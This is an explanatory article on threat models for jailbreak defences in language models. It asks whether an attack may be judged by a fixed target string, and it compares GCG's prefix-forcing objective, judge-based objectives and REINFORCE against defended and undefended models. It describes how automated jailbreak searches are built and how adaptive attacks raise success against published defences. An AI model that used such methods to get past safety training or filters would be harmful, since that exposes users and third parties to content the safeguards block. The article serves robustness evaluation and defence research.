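# Threat models for jailbreak defences: may the attacker's objective depend on a target string?

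## What does a threat model for a jailbreak defence specify?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give a reply its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, some of it hateful or dangerous, so developers train them further, often on human ratings of their replies, to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones. Researchers call the resulting model aligned, which in this literature means little more than that it tends not to produce harmful content. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented scenarios. From 2023 on, researchers also built algorithms that search for jailbreaks automatically, and a series of proposed defences followed.

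A defence usually comes with a claim, for instance that attacks which used to work most of the time now work on one request in a hundred. The threat model describes the attacker against whom that claim should hold. The strength of the claim depends on the attacks used to test it. Many evaluations let the attacker aim only at one fixed text, such as a reply that begins "Sure, here is", while others count any harmful reply as a success, however the attacker got it.

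Defences act at different points on the way from prompt to reply. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer collects attacks, pairs them with the replies it wants, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) until the model refuses attacks more reliably. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning dominates the field. It adds little computation when the model runs, but must be repeated for every new model.

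Input filters use a classifier or hand-written rules to screen prompts before the model receives them, and block any that look like attacks. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related defence. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all the copies. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies are jailbreaks and returns a reply that agrees with the vote. This works because machine-made prompts tend to fail when a few characters change.

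Output filters check the finished reply and block or rewrite it if it is harmful, so disguising the prompt is less effective against them. Activation detectors read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing, and interrupt the reply when these look like the start of something harmful. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run one.

Developers can combine these defences, and an attack then has to get past all of them. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents an input-side defence, notes that a prompt that defeats its defence must pass the screening and still carry enough harmful intent to draw a harmful reply. The model may no longer understand a prompt disguised heavily enough to pass the filter.

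### The parts of a threat model

Threat models come from computer security, and they were described carefully for machine learning before jailbreaks appeared. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote mainly about image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering pixels slightly. They say a threat model states the conditions under which a defence should be secure and exactly what it guarantees under those conditions. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is impossible to refute if the defence's developer can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope, and trivially false if the attacker may edit the model's weights, which defeats any defence.

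Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. For jailbreaks, it is useful to split capabilities into access, permitted inputs and budget, because evaluations differ on each.

The goal is what the attacker wants from the model. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and attacks on language models have the same split. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built a benchmark, AdvBench, that covers both goals. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must make the model output word for word, and 500 harmful instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. In their tests on Vicuna, an open model of 2023, an older search algorithm called AutoPrompt produced the exact string in 25% of cases and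 a compliant reply in 95%. The two sets use different prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but a model that complies 95% of the time isn't robust, even if it usually doesn't output the exact string. *AISA* (2026), a defence paper, defines a jailbreak broadly, as any user prompt that elicits harmful, unsafe or policy-violating content.

Knowledge means what the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker in *AISA*'s threat model does not know which defences the provider runs, and most commonly writes a prompt directly or copies one from an online forum. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, and the defender may keep only a small, easily replaced secret, like a cryptographic key. Under that assumption, the test that matters is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.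 A test with an ignorant attacker still measures how well the defence stops people who paste in old prompts, and they may well account for most of a provider's hostile traffic.

A threat model should specify the attacker's access to the model separately from their knowledge of the defence, because an attacker may have read every paper on a defence and still reach the model only through a chat window. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. At one, the outputs include probabilities for the candidate next words, and at the other they are only text. *DoubtProbe* assumes the most restricted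 kind of attacker, who can submit any text and see the final outcome but cannot see weights, gradients, hidden states or the internals of the safety classifier.

Black-box access limits an attacker less than it seems to, because the attacker can prepare an attack on other models, called surrogates, before trying it on the closed one. Xu and colleagues allow this in their threat model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models only, and the suffixes then often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2.

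For images, a threat model can define the permitted inputs with a formula. The altered picture x′ must lie within a small distance ε of the original x, so D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and a person would still see the same thing. Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent because the user may type anything, and their threat models list forbidden moves instead. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, accepts suffixes of any length but does not let the attacker change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or prefill the reply (write its first words on the model's behalf). Xu and colleagues also exclude prefilling, along with fine-tuning and access to the training data, to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour. Excluding prefilling matters a good deal for attacks that aim at an opening such as "Sure, here is", because an attacker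 who can prefill the reply can type those words directly, without searching for a prompt that produces them.

A threat model also specifies the attacker's budget of queries, computing power and time. Robey and colleagues estimate that a default run of GCG, the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses about 256,000 queries to produce a single suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses 20 or fewer per prompt. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't consider it secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the techniques within each group it compares the same query budget, because real attackers pay for queries and risk detection when they send many suspicious ones. Either choice is defensible if the author states it. Without a stated budget, success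 rates are hard to interpret, because repeated attempts alone can raise them substantially. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker succeeds on 5% of requests with one try each and on about 92% with fifty (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

### The judge and the success criterion

Before anyone can measure whether an attacker reached the goal, the goal needs a more exact form, and Robey and colleagues supply a compact notation. G is the request, the harmful question or task that the attacker wants answered. P is the prompt the attacker sends, LLM(P) is the reply, and JB is a function that returns 1 if a reply is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's problem is then:

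find P such that JB(LLM(P)) = 1

P depends on G. When the attacker appends a suffix S to the request, P is the concatenation [G; S]. The function JB is the judge, and the test it applies is the success criterion. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of JB over a set of n requests with their suffixes:

ASR = (1/n) · Σⱼ JB(LLM([Gⱼ; Sⱼ]))

No target string appears in the problem. Robey and colleagues introduce T, a specific text such as "Sure, here's how to" followed by the request, only when they list four ways researchers have built JB: checking the reply for T, passing the reply to a second language model, having people label it, or training a classifier. Checking for T is an odd method to rely on alone, because if T is "Sure, here is a phishing email", a reply can open with exactly those words and then give advice on how to spot one.

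The notation leaves the request out of JB, but in practice a judge needs it, because a reply can be unpleasant without giving the attacker what they asked for. Xu and colleagues therefore define a judge that takes the reply and the original request. They don't give the judge the prompt the attacker sent, because the attack may have rewritten the request so thoroughly that nobody could match a reply against it.

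Researchers do not agree on what the judge should test. According to *JailMeter* (2026), some studies score how toxic a reply is and others how harmful, and most now use a language model for the scoring. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks authors to specify whether success means a policy violation, the absence of a refusal, useful help towards a prohibited goal, or a task demonstrably completed. The same reply can succeed under one criterion and fail under another. A harassing message is harmful as soon as the model writes it, but instructions for a dangerous activity may need to be correct and usable before they help anyone.

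*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also asks whether a percentage counts single answers or requests with at least one success in several attempts. In Zou and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, one of their short suffixes worked for 47.4% of requests, while at least one of their four suffixes worked for 86.6%.

Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the attack has the same name. Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for GCG on single requests against Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023. Chao and colleagues ran GCG with its default settings against the same model on their own 100 requests and got 3%. They attributed the gap mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Judges also make errors. Chao and colleagues bar submitted attacks and defences from using their benchmark's judge, to prevent overfitting to it. SmoothLLM's majority vote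 needs a judge inside the defence, so they tested it with a different judge from the one that scores the results.

### The objective, and how GCG builds one

JB is a poor guide for a search because it returns 0 for almost every prompt, so it does not distinguish between a failing prompt that came close and one that did not. Many attack algorithms therefore optimise another quantity, called the objective, which changes a little with each change to the prompt.

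GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes as its objective the negative log-probability of a target string given the request plus suffix. Write T as a sequence of tokens t₁ … t_H, a token being a word or a piece of one. Then:

L(S) = −log p(T | [G; S]) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | [G; S], t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A smaller L means the model is more likely to begin its reply with T. GCG repeatedly swaps single tokens in the suffix, using gradients to shortlist replacements and keeping the candidate with the lowest loss. An example with a three-token target shows how the sum behaves. Its probabilities are made up, and its logarithms are natural.

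| Token of T | Probability, first suffix | −log p | Probability, later suffix | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "," | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "here" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Whole target | 0.009 | 4.71 | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The model would open with the target in about one in 110 replies with the first suffix and about one in three with the later one. Nearly all of the initial loss comes from "Sure", as expected, because a model about to refuse starts with some other word. Once it has written "Sure", the rest of the phrase is fairly likely to follow.

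Zou and colleagues had considered a more direct target, the harmful text itself. They rejected it because it treats one answer as correct when many would serve the attacker, and because it ties the suffix to one request when they wanted a universal prompt, which works for many requests. They instead chose an affirmative prefix, an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, on the intuition that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to comply. The prefix restates the request because, if the objective covers only the first token, the search can settle on a suffix that makes the model agree to something else, such as telling a joke. The loss would then be low even though the attack had failed.

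A longer T narrows the gap between the objective and the success criterion but doesn't close it. The loss L has no term for tokens after the end of T, so a reply may begin with T and then turn into a refusal. A reply may also start with "Step one" and give the attacker everything without ever containing T, so L can stay high for a suffix that works. Zou and colleagues kept the objective and the criterion separate in their experiments. GCG optimised towards the affirmative prefix, but an attack on a harmful instruction succeeded if the reply made a reasonable attempt to comply, with human judgement where necessary. Chao and colleagues also separate the two in their dataset, which supplies an affirmative target with each request for attacks that use one, while a judge decides whether the attack succeeded.

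The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models and tested it along the way on models they had no access to. The loss dropped steeply and then levelled off. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then declined as optimisation continued, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the open models.

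### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

A robustness claim covers every attack that the threat model permits, including those nobody has tried. Call a request safe if no permitted prompt draws a jailbreak for it, and let robustness be the share of safe requests. An attack that breaks 30 requests out of 100 proves that at most 70 are safe. One that breaks none proves that at most 100 are, which everybody knew beforehand. For any attack A, then:

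robustness ≤ 1 − ASR(A)

Chao and colleagues warn that attacks prepared on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Their results show how loose such a bound can be. Against Llama 2, GCG broke 3% of the requests, while an attack that combines a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix broke 90% of the same requests under the same judge. Someone who ran only GCG could have reported 97% robustness, when the true figure was at most 10%.

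Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on the number of safe requests if the evaluator counts a request as broken when any of them breaks it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for images. If one attack breaks requests 1 to 20 and another breaks 15 to 40, at most 60 of 100 requests are safe, though neither attack alone broke more than 26. Finding the exact number would require trying every permitted prompt, which is possible in principle but not in practice. Random sampling is no substitute, because it can miss rare failures that a methodical attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

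For many defences, the reported attack success rate has been a lower bound far below the true rate. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against related attacks that hide instructions in a model's input data. Most had originally reported success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. They conclude that an empirical test can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

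A failed adaptive attack also calls for caution. Robey and colleagues adapted GCG to attack SmoothLLM and found the adapted version no stronger than ordinary GCG. The defence may be good, or the adaptation may be poor. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes a test that adaptive attacks should outperform all others. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof, and SmoothLLM has one, which rests on an assumption about how fragile the attacker's suffix is.

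The upper bound holds only if the judge was right about the replies it counted and the attack stayed within the threat model. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack outside the threat model may teach people something useful, but does not break a defence that was never claimed to stop it. So if a threat model is allowed to name the attacker's target string T, an attack that ignores T and gets a harmful reply some other way falls outside what is claimed for the defence.

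Failure is especially hard to interpret when the attack is GCG, since Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable in 2025. There may be no suffix that draws a harmful reply. There may be one that the search missed, which a longer run or a better algorithm could find. Or the harmful replies that a suffix can draw may begin with words other than T, in which case more searching for T might not find them.

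## In what ways can an attack depend on a target string?

A target string T can have three roles in an attack. It can be the success criterion, so that the attack succeeds only if the model outputs exactly T. It can guide the search, so that the algorithm looks for a prompt that makes T likely, but any harmful reply counts as success. It can also be something the attacker must know beforehand, because an attacker can't optimise towards a text they don't have. Two evaluations that both involve a target string may therefore test very different attackers.

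### The exact text as the success criterion

The two halves of AdvBench, the benchmark from Zou and colleagues, illustrate the first two roles. In the harmful-strings task, T is the success criterion. The strings run from 3 to 44 tokens (16 on average), and the search may change the whole prompt to obtain them. In the harmful-behaviours task, T only guides the search. The prompt contains a harmful instruction, and the search can change only a suffix after it.

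GCG minimises the same kind of loss in both tasks, L = −log p(T | P), where T is the target string and P is the prompt, but a low loss means something different in each. In the harmful-strings task, T is everything the attacker wants, so e^−L is the probability of success and every drop in the loss makes success more likely. Researchers call such an objective consistent, meaning that a better value always indicates a stronger attack. In the harmful-behaviours task, T is only an affirmative prefix, and e^−L is the probability that the reply opens with it.

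Exact strings were harder to obtain than compliant replies on Vicuna, where GCG produced 88% of the strings and a compliant reply to 99% of the requests. On Llama 2 the two rates were nearly equal, at 57% and 56%, while the older AutoPrompt algorithm reached 3% and 45%. In the harmful-strings task, the search had more freedom and the loss measured exactly what the attacker wanted. Either could explain why GCG did so well on that task, and the experiment can't separate them. Whatever the explanation, resistance on one task is a poor predictor of resistance on the other.

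Some attackers need a specific output. When an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, the goal is often one particular action, such as sending an email. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that an evaluator can check directly whether the assistant took that action. Someone who wants instructions for a dangerous activity, however, rarely cares about the wording.

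Some evaluators have searched replies for stock refusal phrases as a simple substitute for judging harm. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* that this method counts empty or repetitive replies as successful attacks and misses harmful replies that happen to include a refusal phrase or a remark about legality.

### The text as an aid to the search

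Li and colleagues use T only to guide the search. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their white-box attack adjusts the embeddings of the words in the request until the model is likely to begin a compliant reply. They call the target "only an optimization scaffold, not the success criterion", and count the attack as successful if the reply contains the harmful information, whether or not T appears.

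Their procedure uses three separate signals. The loss on T guides the search, a list of refusal phrases determines whether to stop or try again with a different target, and a language-model judge determines at the end whether the attack worked. They deliberately kept the judge out of the search to avoid tuning the attack to the measure used to rank it. The drawback is that if an empty reply passes the refusal-phrase check, the attack stops early and looks weaker than it is.

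Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, treat unsafe replies as a set, from which the attacker commonly picks one and searches for a prompt that produces it. In their own test, a reply is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" anywhere, but they search for prompts that make the reply start with "Purple". A reply that first mentions purple in its fifth sentence still counts as a success, although they were not searching for it.

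### The text as something the attacker must know

An attacker needs almost no prior knowledge to write an affirmative prefix. Anyone who can state the request can write an opening that agrees to it, and Li and colleagues call this trivial. In the harmful-strings task, the attacker must already have the entire harmful text, which raises the question of what they gain by getting the model to repeat it.

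Other attacks fall between these extremes. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) takes its openings from replies by "uncensored" models, which are open models fine-tuned to stop refusing. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) sometimes starts from a harmful reply that an earlier attack drew from a less protected version of the same model. Such an attacker doesn't need to know the answer but does need another model that will give one. A threat model that states what the attacker knows should also cover these replies.

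### The oracle objective and the prefix-forcing objective

Zhu and colleagues write down the objective an attacker would choose if computing power were no obstacle, and call it the oracle objective. Let Y be the set of all replies that the judge would accept as a harmful answer to the request G. The attacker then looks for the prompt P that minimises:

oracle loss = −log Σ p(y | P), summed over every reply y in Y

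The sum of the probabilities of all harmful replies is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer in any wording. A prompt that gives one harmful reply a high probability scores the same as a prompt that spreads that probability over thousands of harmful replies.

The prefix-forcing objective, which GCG uses, replaces the sum with the probability of one opening:

prefix-forcing loss = −log p(T | P)

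The probability of an opening is also a sum over full replies, because a reply that begins with T can continue in any way at all. If c stands for a continuation:

p(T | P) = Σ p(T followed by c | P), summed over every c

The oracle objective therefore adds up the probabilities of all harmful complete replies, while the prefix-forcing objective adds up the probabilities of all complete replies that begin with T.

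Nobody can compute the oracle sum directly because Y is too large. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁴⁸ possible replies of 100 tokens, and the judge would have to classify them all. The prefix-forcing loss needs only one probability for each token of T, and these can all be computed in a single run of the model.

Alternatively, the attacker could sample some replies, have the judge score them, and use the average score as an estimate. But a well-trained model rarely gives a harmful reply at the start of an attack. If it does so once in 10,000 replies, a hundred samples will contain no harmful reply 99% of the time, and the estimate will be zero for nearly every prompt the search tries. The attacker also has no direct way to compute a gradient, because a judge usually scores a reply only after the model has finished writing it, as Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain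 in *NonTextual Target Attack*. Even with unlimited computing power, the contents of Y would depend on the judge, because, as Rando and colleagues point out, "harmful" has no formal meaning.

The prefix-forcing objective avoids all this by counting a different set of replies, so it can rank two prompts in the wrong order. The probabilities below are made up.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
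| Reply opens with T and is harmful | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Reply opens with T and is harmless | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Reply opens differently and is harmful | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Reply opens differently and is harmless | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Prefix-forcing loss | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| Oracle loss | 2.66 | 0.71 |

A search that minimises the prefix-forcing loss would keep prompt A and discard prompt B, even though A gets a harmful reply 7% of the time and B gets one 49% of the time.

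Both errors occur in practice. Geisler and colleagues show a GCG attack on Gemma, an open model from Google, in which the suffix made the model open with T more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model was asked how to plant a bomb on a plane. It opened with the target, then explained how to plant and water seeds. All three public judges they tested marked this reply unsafe. Zhu and colleagues call an objective misspecified when it rewards replies like these.

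A target string is called overconstrained when it demands an opening that the model wouldn't naturally use. Llama 3, Meta's open model of 2024, usually begins a helpful reply with "Here", while the usual target begins with "Sure". A harmful answer in the model's ordinary style therefore doesn't match the target, and the search is directed at forcing an unfamiliar first word.

Some researchers still treat the two objectives as equivalent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) equates a minimal loss on the opening with a maximal probability of a harmful answer. A short decomposition shows what that would require:

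P(harmful) = p(T) · P(harmful | reply opens with T) + (1 − p(T)) · P(harmful | reply opens differently)

Minimising the prefix-forcing loss directly raises only p(T). If p(T) reaches 1, the probability of harm equals P(harmful | reply opens with T), which may be high or close to zero. Treating p(T) as equivalent to the probability of harm is a fair approximation if the model always complies once it has agreed, as Zou and colleagues hoped, but it fails if the model agrees and then doesn't comply.

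### From a fixed target to none

Attack designers have gradually loosened the target string. With a fixed target, the strictest kind, the attacker writes one template ("Sure, here is" plus the request restated) and uses it unchanged for every request and every model.

The next step is to choose the target for each model and request before the search begins. Zhu and colleagues generate many candidate openings and score each on how often the model continues from it to a complete and relevant harmful answer, which addresses misspecification. They also score how likely the model is to produce the opening, which addresses overconstraint. These measures often conflict, because a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is less likely to appear. The attack can also accept any of several openings by replacing the oracle objective's sum over all harmful replies with a sum over those openings.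 This brings it closer to the oracle, though a harmful reply with an unlisted opening still does not count towards the objective. Li and colleagues go slightly further by changing the target after a failed round, following a schedule set in advance.

An attack can also draw new targets from the model during the search. In each round, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) samples the model's replies to the current adversarial prompt, scores them for harmfulness, relevance and other qualities, and uses the scores to choose the next target. The model might already produce a sampled reply, so the search has to change the model's output less than it would to elicit a phrase the attacker invented.

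The method of Geisler and colleagues replaces the single target with a weighted set of replies. It maximises the expected score that a judge gives the model's reply. If the judge answers only yes or no, this expectation is the same sum as in the oracle objective. The method estimates it from a few sampled replies, weighting each by its score minus the average score of the others. If the judge gives four replies the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, the harmful reply gets a weight of 1 and each harmless one gets −1/3, so the search makes the harmful reply more likely and the others less likely. A fixed target is the special case in which the attacker always uses T as the sampled reply and gives it the full score.

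If all four replies are harmless, the weights are zero and give the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant that pushes the search away from harmless replies. They also include a ready-made reply in the set, usually the affirmative prefix, so the attack still begins with a target string but can move away from it. In one run on Llama 3, a randomly sampled reply turned harmful at step 7 and the model's most probable reply did so at step 17. The probability of the affirmative prefix rose until then and fell afterwards, because the search was optimising for a different harmful answer.

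Huang and colleagues do not use a written target. Their stated objective is to find a prompt that keeps the meaning of the request and maximises the score a safety classifier gives the reply. They can't optimise this directly, so they alternate between two steps. They adjust a numerical representation of the reply until the classifier rates it unsafe, then adjust the prompt so that the model's output moves towards that representation. Each round still has a target, but an algorithm produces it and the next round replaces it. Their proof that the two steps solve the original problem assumes that text is continuous, although real text is discrete. They also present the method as the first gradient-based attack of its kind. That claim is questionable, because Geisler and colleagues had optimised the probability of harm months earlier and cite a 2024 attack that ran gradients back through a judge.

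The early hand-written jailbreaks had no target string either. Their writers tried a prompt, read the reply and changed the prompt. Rando and colleagues argue that such manual attacks are still better than automated ones at finding the worst cases, so an evaluator who tests only attacks that optimise for T leaves out some of the strongest known attacks.

Without a fixed target, the search depends more on the judge, so an attack can find replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes instead of replies that help the attacker. One experiment by Geisler and colleagues has this weakness because their modified GCG used the same judge during the search and in the final count. They inspected random examples and saw no systematic problem. A second attack, which used a different judge during the search, also improved on four of the five models and slightly on the fifth. A search for a fixed prefix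 can't exploit the judge's mistakes because it doesn't use the judge.

### The comparison with image classifiers

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, calls an attack targeted if it aims at one specific wrong output and untargeted if any error counts as success.

In image classification, the choice between targeted and untargeted attacks causes little trouble because the set of wrong answers is finite and known. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 wrong answers for each image. An evaluator who has only a targeted attack can run it once for each wrong label and count the classifier as broken if any run succeeds. This may be slow, but it covers every possible error. The only remaining doubt is whether each search was good enough to find an adversarial image if one exists.

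The evaluator can also skip the list. The label probabilities add up to 1, so the total probability of a wrong answer is 1 − p(correct label). An untargeted attack can therefore maximise the loss on the correct label, which is the image equivalent of the oracle objective and needs only one calculation.

Neither shortcut works for language models, because the evaluator can't run one attack per harmful reply, and there is no single correct reply whose probability could be subtracted from 1. The closest substitute is to make refusals less likely, and Zhu and colleagues mention attacks that do so. But a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and a reply that isn't a refusal may still be empty, off-topic or wrong. An attack that aims for one fixed opening to the reply is like a targeted attack that tries only one wrong label.

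### The disputed question

A threat model may restrict what counts as success. For example, a developer can claim that no permitted prompt makes the model output a certain text, and one prompt that produces the text refutes the claim. Such claims can be useful in research. Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, formally defined problems for the scientific study of robustness, because researchers can measure progress on them. The developer must not, however, present the result as protection against harmful replies in general.

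A threat model can separately restrict what the attacker optimises. The developer then claims that the defence prevents harmful replies, as determined by a judge, but considers only attackers who search for prompts by making the target string T more likely. This restricts the attacker's search method as well as the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and resources.

It is disputed whether the claim that a defence prevents harmful replies may cover only attackers who optimise for a given target string. If it may, a prompt that draws a harmful reply would refute the claim if the attacker found it by optimising for that string, but not if the attacker found the same prompt another way.

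## How much does a fixed target string overstate robustness?

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a stronger attack on the same model and requests shows how loose that bound was. Let F be an attack with a fixed target string and B the strongest attack anyone has tried. If an evaluator takes 1 − ASR(F) as the model's robustness, then:

overstatement ≥ ASR(B) − ASR(F)

The difference measures the effect of the target string only if the judge was right about B's successes and F and B are otherwise the same attack. Published comparisons rarely meet both conditions, and the gaps they report range from below zero to more than 60 points.

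### What a consistent objective guarantees

Geisler and colleagues take the idea of a consistent objective, one whose better values always mean a stronger attack, from Tramèr and colleagues, who studied attacks on classifiers in 2020. For jailbreaks it can be written as a condition. Let h(P) be the probability that prompt P draws a harmful reply. An objective L that the attacker minimises is consistent if, for every pair of prompts:

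L(P₁) < L(P₂) implies h(P₁) > h(P₂)

One pair that breaks the rule is enough to make an objective inconsistent, and the invented prompts A and B from the earlier comparison of the prefix-forcing and oracle objectives are such a pair. The prefix loss was lower for A, although A drew a harmful reply 7% of the time and B 49%. A better search wouldn't help, because only about 8% of the replies to A that opened with T were harmful. If the algorithm improved A until the model opened with T every time, and that share stayed the same, the loss would be zero but h would be only about 0.08, far below B's 0.49.

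An evaluator who samples one reply to the improved prompt will see a harmless one about 92% of the time, and might then record the request as safe. With ten samples, the evaluator would still miss the harm in about 42% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for B.

How much the prefix loss misleads an evaluator therefore depends mainly on how often a model continues with harmful content after writing T.

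### Changing only the target string

Zhu and colleagues measured how often models carry on after the target string. They took 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench, leaving out a few especially sensitive topics, and ran GCG with the usual "Sure, here is" target 800 times in total against Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all released in 2023 or 2024. They labelled every reply by hand, counting it as a success only if it agreed to the request and was complete, on-topic, detailed and realistic.

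They sorted the failures into three kinds. In a direct refusal, the model declines from the start. In an incomplete reply, it writes the opening and then stops or goes back to refusing. In an unfaithful reply, it continues at length but answers something else, for example by moving the request into the plot of a video game.

On every model, about 90% of the attacks failed, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright and never gave an incomplete reply. Gemma 2 rarely refused outright and usually gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer, which a check for the target string would have counted as a success.

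Attacks that ended with a lower prefix loss did not succeed more often, as they should have if the loss were consistent. Direct refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful replies replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

The search might still have been the cause, so Zhu and colleagues removed it. They prefilled the reply with the target, which amounts to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, yet the success rate was not significantly higher than under the GCG attack. This is the most direct evidence that the objective itself was the problem, because no improvement to GCG could bring the loss below zero.

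Doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens gave a similar result. The success rate rose from 13% to 16% on Llama 3 and didn't rise on Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Llama 2 was the exception, with a rise from 13% to 26%. That fits the pattern of failures, since Llama 2 mostly refused outright, and a stronger search can help when a model fails to produce the target opening.

Zhu and colleagues then left GCG unchanged but replaced the usual target with an opening selected for each model and request. The table gives their success rates in percent with one target per request. In the two middle columns, GCG could change only a 40-token suffix, and in the last two it could write the entire 40-token prompt.

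| Model | Suffix, usual target | Suffix, selected target | Whole prompt, usual target | Whole prompt, selected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 26 | 39 | 42 | 73 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 70 | 14 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 | 17 | 54 | 47 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 | 10 | 51 | 7 | 51 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama 3, and its introduction reports a rise from 16% to 70%. Both are correct. The abstract's figures are for the whole prompt, and the introduction's are for the suffix, which is the setting most GCG evaluations use.

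Because the search algorithm, the requests and the judge stayed the same, this comparison is the cleanest available measurement of the effect of the choice of target. On Llama 3, an evaluator who attacked with a suffix and the usual target could have reported 84% robustness when the true figure was at most 30%. The new target was still a fixed string, so much of the error came from using a bad target rather than from using any target.

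The result has two weaknesses. The same judge helped select the targets and scored the final replies, which could favour openings that this judge happens to score highly. However, the gains remained when three other judges scored the whole-prompt results. Selecting the targets also took extra work and access, because it required sampling 25 continuations of each candidate opening from the model under attack. Even an attacker who is not allowed to prefill the final reply therefore has to prefill replies while preparing the attack, and a threat model should include this requirement.

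### Optimising for judged harm

Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the expected score that a judge gives the reply. If the judge scores each reply y with a number R(y) between 0 and 1, this is:

E[R] = Σ p(y | P) · R(y), summed over every reply y

If the judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 are harmful. The average score then equals h(P), so a higher average always means a stronger attack. Geisler and colleagues call the objective "asymptotically" consistent because an algorithm can sample only a few replies at each step, which makes its estimate noisy.

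The search also needs to know how E[R] changes when the prompt changes. The score of a given reply stays the same, so only its probability matters, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore:

∇E[R] = Σ p(y | P) · R(y) · ∇log p(y | P)

The right-hand side is again an average over replies, so a few sampled replies are enough to estimate it, and no gradient has to pass through the judge. This method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992, in reinforcement learning. If T is the only sample and its score is 1, the estimate is ∇log p(T | P), the gradient that GCG uses.

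Geisler and colleagues tested both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own judge, and kept GCG's other settings unchanged. The attack success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. It rose only from 86% to 95% on Vicuna, as one would expect for a model with little resistance.

The difference was larger on a defended model. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal computation when it starts to produce harmful content. Against Llama 3 with this defence, GCG with the affirmative prefix succeeded on 2% of requests and REINFORCE on 23%. The abstract gives 50%, but for an easier test that covers only requests that had already yielded a harmful reply from the undefended Llama 3, and that starts the attack from those replies. If these were the 73% of requests that REINFORCE broke on the undefended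 model, the attack would have broken at least 36% of all the requests.

Even a 23% attack success rate lowers the highest robustness an evaluator could claim for the defence from 98% to 77%. However, the successes may be less useful to an attacker than this rate suggests, because the defended model often began to stutter late in its replies.

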